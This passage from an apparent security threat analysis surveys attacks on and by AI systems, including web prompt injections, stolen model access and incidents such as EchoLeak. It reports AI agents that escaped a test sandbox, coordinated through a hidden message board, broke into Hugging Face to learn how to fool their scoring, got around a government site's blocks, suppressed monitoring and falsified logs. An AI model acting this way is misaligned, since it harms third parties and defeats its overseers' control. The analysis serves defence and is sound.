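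Unit 42 also describes thirteen cases individually. They include an accessibility writer's page with a request for the word "cabbage" five million times, and two websites with instructions for an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. In the most elaborate case, a seller of fake military glasses put 24 hidden attempts on a page to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. The seller labelled the methods in the page's code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an AI advertisement reviewer in use.

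Other criminals have clearly targeted agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns. One disguised a payment scam as software documentation, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages.

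It is less clear whether anyone is organising attacks on a large scale. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took identical wording on several domains as a sign of organised tools. Copying would explain the identical wording equally well. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in their data. One of these templates, a request to repeat a fixed text forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, which looks more like a snippet that website owners share than a criminal campaign.

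### Model servers that anyone can use

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, where researchers can find it by scanning.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Other counts are far lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 10,600 in September 2025. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack reports that security researchers at Cisco Talos found 1,139 that same month with the search engine Shodan, and that the same query returned more than 25,000 when insecurestack ran it in April 2026.

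Much of the difference comes from the method. SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared at any time in nearly ten months, and it saw 36% of them only once. A home computer can also count as several hosts if its internet address changes. About 23,000 hosts stayed reachable. Censys found over a quarter of its hosts on non-standard ports, which a simpler scan would miss. Some of the growth on Shodan probably reflects better indexing, though insecurestack doubts that this explains a 22-fold increase.

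These figures count opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. Censys sent two harmless questions to each of the 10,600 hosts in its study, and only 1,500 answered at least one. But 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised that their models could use tools. An attacker who reaches such a server may not need to hide instructions in an email, because they can send it requests directly.

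IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* reports that the security company Sysdig caught someone using an exposed Ollama server to run an automated attack tool. Sysdig saw the tool being tested but did not see it used against a third party.

### Stolen model access

Attackers who want a more powerful model can steal access to one. In "LLMjacking", they use somebody else's credentials to run a paid AI model at the victim's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Mandiant handled several of these incidents in 2026, affecting finance, retail, technology and transport, and that some bills reached $1 million.

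The thieves usually started with a stolen cloud credential, such as an account key or a session token. One group collected keys that programmers had left in public code and tested them with requests too small to set off an alert. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an intruder who kept creating and deleting accounts to get around usage limits, and watched the victim's billing page to track the cost of the theft.

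Some groups break in and others resell the access. A service called Jet Night offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

This kind of theft requires no knowledge of machine learning. It is also easier to count than prompt injection, because a victim will notice a bill for $1 million. Smaller thefts may well go unnoticed.

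The insurer could limit its loss by capping its account's daily spending. But a thief who reached the cap would also stop the claims assistant from working, so the assistant needs a key and a cap separate from those that engineers use for experiments. A cap would not limit other kinds of damage. Help Net Security describes one intrusion in which the attacker also searched the victim's databases for passwords and sensitive data.

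### Attackers who use AI

Stolen model access also helps criminals attack organisations that use no AI. On 24 November 2026, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used agent software designed for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The NCSC said that this made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

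UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes how the tools look for systems reachable from the internet, try weak passwords, and abuse the endpoints through which programs request data. Within minutes, they can find a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The reports do not give the number of incidents, so they show that attacks are rising but not by how much.

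An attack using AI is different from an attack on AI. A person who types a malicious email to the claims assistant attacks an AI system without using one, while an AI agent that guesses the password to a payroll database attacks a system that isn't AI. The NCSC's finding is therefore not evidence that prompt injection has become more common.

These tools still matter to anyone who runs an AI system, because they look for weaknesses that the ordinary computers around the model have. If one of the insurer's engineers leaves a test copy of the assistant open to the internet, an attacker's agent could find it the same day. The familiar defences are strong authentication, few exposed services, and somebody who knows what is connected.

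In the earlier calculation, a malicious email cost £5 and brought in £2 on average, so it was not worth sending. If an agent can write and send it for 5p, it makes an average profit of £1.95. This is an extrapolation, because the NCSC observed break-ins rather than injections, but injection doesn't seem harder to automate.

The description "not novel" may also soon be out of date. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. The title of a December post by the NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), is much more urgent.

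### Which attacks are common

Nobody has measured all these threats in the same units, so any ranking is rough. Going by the number of attempts that observers have seen, it would look like this:

| Threat | What observers counted | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simple evasion | 9,000 doubtful phishing pages in a month at one company | Extra work for experts; successes not counted |
| Injections to deter, prank or promote | Most of 15,387 on the web | Mostly a nuisance |
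| Injections to destroy or steal | At most 170 of the same 15,387 | No confirmed success in these studies |
| Theft of model access | "Several" incidents handled by one firm in 2026 | Up to $1 million each |
| Evasion with gradients | None found | None found |

Theft of model access would come first if we ranked attacks by confirmed losses. The table omits exposed servers because the scans counted how many were open, not how many were broken into. It also omits poisoning, model stealing and membership inference, because none of these studies could have detected them.

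Researchers have prioritized attacks in a different order. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, and only three gave a cost in money. Key theft is hardly treated as a machine learning research topic, although it may be the most expensive item in the table for a company that rents its model. Research on prompt injection has moved closer to practice, but it concentrates on hijacking agents, while most injections on the web are meant as a nuisance to crawlers.

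### Whether rare attacks matter

Observers rarely see gradient attacks, which is a fairly good argument that the insurer can ignore them. Spammers and phishers have had a financial incentive to beat deep learning detectors for years, and simple tricks have evidently been good enough. However, finding no gradient attacks in a small sample does not rule out a low rate. An investigator might also fail to recognise one, since the changes it makes can be too slight to see.

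The argument is much weaker for attacks on agents. The web studies could not cover email, which is how an attacker would reach the claims assistant, and they missed most social media. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases in text, so they would overlook instructions in images and many in other languages. A careful attacker can also show the injection only to AI agents and serve an innocent page to everyone else. Common Crawl publishes monthly snapshots, so it would probably miss a page that was online for a single day. The researchers mostly found crude injections that stay up for months, which are the easiest to find.

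The insurer can partly close this gap by searching last year's claims emails for the known templates. If it finds none, the emails probably contain no copied attacks, but they could still contain newly written ones.

Attackers have also had a shortage of targets. Google reasons that AI systems used to be poor targets because they often could not carry out a malicious action reliably, even when an injection worked. Suppose a page that tells agents to send $5,000 costs $200 to set up and works on one in a thousand of the agents that have a payment tool. Each visit from such an agent earns the attacker $5 on average. With 20 visits a month, the page earns $100, which is less than it cost to set up. If more agents gain access to money and visits rise to 2,000 a month, the same injection earns $10,000 at the same success rate.

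The October 2025 crawl is therefore weak evidence of how many such pages there will be once agents that can pay are common. Attackers might still prefer easier routes, as phishers did. The insurer doesn't need to settle this before it limits what the assistant can pay, because a payment limit also reduces the loss from a stolen password or a misread policy.

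## What incident reports show

Incident investigators start from the damage and work backwards, so their reports can show how a small mistake turns into a loss, which a count of injections on web pages cannot. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have fairly detailed accounts of what an intruder could reach, which boundary failed and who noticed. In three, outsiders found or exploited the weakness. In the other two, an AI agent went beyond what its operator had authorised, without any outside attacker.

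### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's own emails and documents. In 2025 the company Aim Security found that a stranger could steal this material by sending an email containing instructions for the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack, known as EchoLeak. Copilot followed the instructions, collected other data that it had permission to read, and put the data into a web request that the attacker could observe. The recipient did not have to click on anything.

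The boundary between a stranger's message and the company's internal documents failed. For the reasons given in the arguments from design, nobody can rely on the model to maintain that boundary. Copilot had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, so removing any one of them would have prevented the theft. The easiest to remove was probably Copilot's ability to send data out, which could have been done by stopping it from contacting unfamiliar addresses.

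*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but EchoLeak later used the same combination of access to user data and untrusted text, and did not require a click.

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for everyone because Copilot runs on the company's servers. It reported no known use of the flaw against customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes the flaw as the first real-world exploit of its kind. It affected a real product, but the only known theft was the researchers' demonstration. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, but neither score estimates how likely an attack was.

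A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user connected it to Gmail. OpenAI received a report of it in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim might have found no trace of the theft in their own network logs. An insurer that rents its assistant could miss a theft for the same reason.

### Tokens stolen from Drift

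Drift is a chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Its customers connected it to their other systems with OAuth tokens, which are keys that let one program use another without a password. In August 2025, intruders stole these tokens and used them to export large amounts of data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores sales and customer records. Google Threat Intelligence Group dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. *Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 possibly affected organisations.

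The boundary between a supplier and its customers failed because the tokens worked for whoever held them, so nobody had to deceive the chat agent. According to the security company Field Effect, Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, twelve days after the first known thefts. Google did not confirm until 28 August that the thieves also had tokens for Drift's email product. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that they had used some of those tokens on 9 August to open a small number of mailboxes. Between 20 and 28 August, a customer that had secured only its Salesforce account could have thought the problem was over.

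Tokens that expire quickly, a common remedy, might not have helped much here because the intruders also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Customers could have limited the loss by giving Drift access only to the records it needed, accepting its token only from Salesloft's own network addresses, and setting an alarm for bulk exports. The incident is close to the insurer's second threat model, the compromised software supplier. An insurer with such a connection could have lost its customer records even if its claims assistant had never followed instructions in a malicious email.

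### The password on McDonald's hiring chatbot

McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants through McHire, a website with a chatbot called Olivia that Paradox.ai built. In late June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into its administration pages using "123456" as both the username and the password. Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025) reports that the login belonged to a test account abandoned since 2019 and the break-in took 30 minutes.

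The site had a second flaw besides the password. ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald’s Job Applications at Risk* (2025) reports that the researchers applied for a job at a sample restaurant, slightly changed their application number, and received another applicant's data because the site did not check whether they had permission to see it. AI Incident Database's *McDonald’s AI hiring tool’s password ‘123456’ exposed data of 64M applicants* (2025) adds that applicants' conversations with Olivia were also accessible.

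Deleting the old account would have stopped this particular break-in, but the missing permission check was the more serious fault because someone with a legitimate login might also have found it. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that 64 million records were accessible, with names, email addresses and phone numbers. That total doesn't show how many records were copied, and some people may have applied more than once. Paradox.ai called the lapse isolated and said it did not affect other customers. Krebs on Security questioned whether it was isolated, citing other recent breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam.

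### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's production servers over a weekend. The company did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had carried out the break-in.

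OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to write a working attack on software with a known weakness. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a shared package store that could fetch files from outside. Agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet.

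OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that it had several chances to stop this.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team saw an agent exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to the test and let the test continue |
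| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the intrusion, rebuilt Artifactory and removed the shared credential |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Had restarted the tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
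| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Investigated an alert and connected its agents to the break-in |

According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI thought its early July repairs had solved the problem. The repairs had closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but the agents could still reach the shared package store and look for other routes.

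To enter Hugging Face, the agents first collected 14 user credentials from a public dataset. They then uploaded a dataset file that exposed secrets from Hugging Face's servers when the servers processed it. About 11 hours later, agents were running commands on a server, and within another 13 hours they had administrator access across several groups of servers. In total, they ran code on 41 processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

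Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the activity, and Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, about two and a half days after the first secrets leaked. It then tried to analyse the agents' actions with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. The insurer could avoid the same delay by choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

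The known harm was modest for an intrusion this deep. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests. Hugging Face also had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. It found no tampering with public models, which many organisations download.

Either company could have prevented the break-in with conventional controls. OpenAI could have supplied packages from a store with no internet connection, or stopped the test on 27 June. Hugging Face could have processed uploaded datasets on isolated machines that held no useful credentials.

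### Why the agents attacked

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined why OpenAI's agents acted as they did. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a message board and used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

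Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as proof of a successful attack. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject a code obtained by cheating. Because they expected this check, they tried a different route, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox.

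On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that the state's attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

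OpenAI's timeline supports much of California's argument. By 27 June, its responders knew that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to get further into the network. Agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, although OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July break-in. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board at the time. That may explain the decision to continue, but it is also evidence that OpenAI had no reliable way to get such a warning to the right people.

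### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent, given the task of researching public spending on medicine, had broken into an Australian government website in June, before any of this became public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents the government released on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then went to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It had no account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

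The boundary between a public web page and the server behind it failed. This was a conventional flaw, and repairing it would have stopped the agent. OpenAI could also have reduced the risk by letting the agent open web pages but not send them unusual requests. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the site had blocked the agent and that the agent "found a way around those blocks".

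Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it after 54 days, while reviewing old test and training runs. It took another 30 days to inform the agency, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's warning went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay after the discovery, but an agency that checks its security inbox once a day would also be slow to learn of an attack in progress.

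The portal held aggregate statistics rather than patients' medical histories or bank details, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* names three other public bodies whose systems the agent may have affected. The known consequences were mostly the government's response, which included a task force and a review of whether the agent's actions broke the law.

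### Including the system in its own threat model

The threat models described so far involve an attacker who wants something from the insurer, but neither OpenAI case has such an attacker. The cases also do not fit neatly into NIST's distinction between attacks and unintended actions, because OpenAI did not intend the agents' actions, but those actions were attacks on other parties.

An organisation that runs agents therefore needs a threat model that puts the agent itself in the attacker's role. The agent's goal is to finish its assigned task. It has the information its operator gives it and whatever it finds along the way. Its capabilities are its tools and credentials, and anything it can reach by combining them. The systems to protect include other people's as well as the operator's.

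Suppose the insurer tells its claims assistant to settle every claim by the end of the day, and the policy database stops responding. An assistant with broad access might find a claims handler's password in an old email, log in to the payment console and pay the claims from there. Filters for malicious instructions would not catch this, because none of the instructions are malicious. A rule in the assistant's prompt against using other people's passwords might help, but only if the model follows it. The redesigned assistant would be unable to log in, because the model that reads emails has no tools.

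Economic deterrence does not work on such an agent either, because effort and the risk of punishment, which might deter a fraudster, do not affect it, and its operator pays for the computing. A control that stops 999 attempts in 1,000 could be enough to discourage a fraudster. But if 700 agents make ten attempts each, the control will fail about seven times, and if the agents share a message board, one success is enough for all of them. The operator has to impose a penalty from outside, for instance by ending a run after several blocked actions.

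According to the Associated Press, California's lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October 2026 report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI argues that its ordinary products are much safer than the models in the test. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its previous level. That is a large improvement for a customer such as the insurer, but the figure is a relative rate from one test, and OpenAI designed the measurement after learning what the agents had done.

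### The cases compared

The Hugging Face break-in appears twice in the table below, because the agents had to get out of one company's system and into another's.

| Case | Boundary that failed | Part specific to AI | Conventional part | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Stranger's email to internal documents | The model obeyed text in an email | Data could leave in a web request | No known theft from customers |
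| Drift | Supplier to customers' records | None | Stolen tokens that stayed valid | Bulk theft of data; over 700 organisations possibly affected |
| McHire | Public to applicants' records | None | Default password, missing permission check | 64 million records exposed |
| Hugging Face: the way out | Test sandbox to internet | Agents left their task and pooled what they learned | Flaws in a shared package store | OpenAI's research systems also compromised |
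| Hugging Face: the way in | Uploaded data to production servers | The intruders were agents | Unsafe data processing, exposed credentials | Private datasets, code and credentials taken |
| Medicare | Public web page to server | The agent kept going after it was refused | The server ran instructions from outside | Non-public files read; no known access to patient records |

Every row includes a conventional weakness. EchoLeak is the only case in which somebody fooled a model, and the only one with no known loss or exposure outside a demonstration. In the two OpenAI cases, AI was the reason the attack happened and spread as quickly as it did, but the agents got in through flaws that a human intruder could also have used. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that the operator's speed and autonomy were new in the Hugging Face break-in,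 but the methods were not. It recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials.

This suggests the insurer should first spend on an inventory of its credentials, forgotten accounts and outside connections. Credentials mattered in three of the five cases, and they largely determined how far an intruder could get. The same inventory would help against the theft of model access described in the previous section.

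Installing updates promptly would not have been enough, however, because OpenAI's agents found flaws in Artifactory that its developer did not know about, so no update existed. Separating the sandbox from the internet would have worked without anyone needing to know about the flaws, so the choice of boundary matters more than the number of known flaws an organisation patches.

The late 2026 disclosures have not overturned this pattern, but they make the two OpenAI cases look less exceptional. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent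 root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

### How far to trust the accounts

The insurer can't work out from these accounts how often such failures happen. Even the figure of 80 incidents is hard to turn into a rate. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of what it said were billions of runs. If all 80 incidents came from two billion runs, the rate is one in 25 million. At that rate, an insurer whose assistant handled 20,000 claims a year, with one run per claim, could expect one incident every 1,250 years. But the Hugging Face break-in counts as a single incident, although 700 agents took part. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents in that test, 1.4% of them attacked another company. Neither rate applies to an assistant that reads claims about burst pipes.

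The published cases are also a biased selection. Researchers like Carroll and Curry look for flaws that make good stories, such as a password of "123456". A company that discovers its own failure can often keep quiet. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because the victim announced it, three days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents. Services Australia had not detected the Medicare breach, so the public would probably not have heard of it if OpenAI had not reviewed its old records and reported what it found.

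Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. A company that tests hacking agents presumably gets many alerts about suspicious network activity, and most may be harmless. This is a reasonable defence of staff who overlook one alert among hundreds, but a weaker defence of the decision on 27 June, because staff had already investigated and found out what the agents were doing.

Claims about what would have worked need the same caution. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident. The pop-up detector that Zhang and colleagues retrained on their own attacks also had a perfect score, but it raised far too many false alarms. Judging OpenAI's monitor would require knowing how many ordinary runs it interrupts and whether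 it catches attacks its designers have not seen.

Even the logs are not entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out larger ones. In a report published the same day, OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts conflict unless they refer to different logs. The insurer can reduce this risk by having the payment service keep a separate record that the assistant cannot change.

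Investigators also reached different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face, working mostly from the agents' actions, inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues also had the agents' messages and reasoning, and found that learning to fool the scoring program was the more important aim. They had better evidence about motive, but had to use AI tools that they describe as often unreliable to read much of it.

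All of the main parties have something to gain or lose. OpenAI is defending a lawsuit, California has to show that the company was at fault, and security vendors sell protection against the attacks they describe. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editorial decisions. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators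 have.

An admission that hurts the party making it deserves more weight than a claim that helps it. OpenAI reported that its staff examined the agents' activity on 27 June and let the test continue, which is probably true because OpenAI had good reason to leave it out. OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm earlier, but this claim helps its case and needs independent evidence.

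## Studies of the people who operate and use AI systems

OpenAI's test continued in June because people chose to continue it, and several of the insurer's controls also depend on human judgement. A claims handler releases the larger payments, an engineer approves what a coding agent does to the payment software, and a security analyst reads the alerts. Experiments and usage data from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often people in these positions stop something harmful.

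### Users of a manipulated agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people office tasks to do with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. In the hiring task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking. In the email task, a malicious message made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

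Each participant saw one of three warnings. Those who saw a disclaimer at the start noticed 8.6% of the attacks, compared with 20% for those who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25% for those interrupted by an alert when the agent produced something suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants correctly described an attack, although about 75% had said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems with AI.

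The stronger warnings probably helped, but the gap between 20% and 25% could be chance, and the paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups. Li and colleagues also argue that technical experts are easier to fool. With the disclaimer, experts noticed 6.8% of the attacks and everyone else noticed 9.6%, a difference that could also be chance, so it is safer to conclude that expertise did not visibly help.

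Every task contained an attack, so it is unknown how many participants would have reported something odd about an uncompromised agent. If some would have, the true detection rates are even lower. The alert also requires software that can recognise suspicious output. An insurer with such software could block the action instead of asking users, who will miss the attack three times in four.

In practice, users may have little to notice. Attackers in the 2026 competition had to hide the harmful action, and Dziemian and colleagues list instructions to act silently among the attackers' strategies.

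### What people do with a clear question

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people stop an agent that goes beyond its task when a permission request shows them what it is about to do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Plain-language descriptions of the actions gave the amount or recipient.

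One group decided on every action and blocked 60% of the overreach. A second group saw only the actions that a language model had already reviewed and found doubtful, and it blocked 54%. A third group began by writing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. It blocked 40%.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so the rules decided very little in advance. Participants therefore received most of the overreach as requests, and they approved two thirds of those. The 20-point gap between the first and third groups has a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. The comparison was not fully randomised, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group that wrote rules.

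The second group's result matters most for the insurer. The model sent participants ten actions to review, including all seven cases of overreach, and they still approved 46% of those seven.

Participants' approvals did depend on the action, however. In the group that decided on everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% approved a public post that the user was away. Participants also had no real money or privacy at stake. Yan's overreach is milder than an attack, so the approval rates are not evidence of how the same people would treat a transfer to a stranger. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so an operator cannot take satisfied users as a sign that the permission system protects them.

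*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) likewise found that users give agents more access than the agents need, and that users become less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes mistakes. Responding to mistakes is sensible, but an agent can do its job well and still be open to attack, so the insurer's staff might be least cautious with the assistant that handles ordinary claims best.

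### Confidential data in unapproved tools

Users can also cause a leak without any attacker by giving confidential data to a tool their employer has not approved. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, published in August 2026, a security chief told interviewers that employees forwarded data to private email accounts so that they could put it into ChatGPT. All but one of the study's 25 participants distrusted the companies that provide language models, yet 19 reported using commercial cloud models in their security work.

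Those 19 may all have had permission. Interviews cannot measure how common forbidden use is, and the researchers warn that participants may have kept quiet about it. Still, the anecdote suggests a problem with simply blocking ChatGPT on office computers. A claims handler who wants a summary of a long medical letter may send it home, where the insurer has no log of what happens to it. An approved tool that can summarize the letter removes most of the reason to do this.

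### What an approval rate leaves out

Developers answer permission requests far more often than other users do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

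It is tempting to conclude that users approve without looking. But nearly all the requests are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer should approve harmless requests. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and f the share of harmless ones that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is then

A = 1 − h × d − (1 − h) × f.

If one request in 5,000 is harmful, the term h × d can change the approval rate A by at most 0.02 percentage points, so A depends almost entirely on f. Four reviewers who each answer all 5,000 requests illustrate the difficulty.

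| Reviewer | Harmful request | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | Refused | 0 | 99.98% |
| Approves everything | Approved | 0 | 100% |
| Fussy and misses the danger | Approved | 150 | 97% |
| Fussy and catches the danger | Refused | 149 | 97% |

The best and worst reviewers have almost the same approval rate, and the last two have identical rates. Telling reviewers apart requires d, the share of harmful requests refused. Ordinary usage data rarely include d, because someone would first have to find the harmful requests that users approved.

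Anthropic measured how often people refuse harmful permission requests. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester refused it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

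Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading because the requests keep coming. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner. If 17% is the rate for a fresh reviewer, more than four fifths of the dangerous commands would get through even without fatigue.

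The experiment probably exaggerates how careless developers are. The paid testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a study could do damage. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published it while making the classifier the default. But even a detection rate several times higher would be poor for a control that people treat as the final safeguard.

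### How developers change the settings

Many developers avoid some or all approval requests. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow every Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

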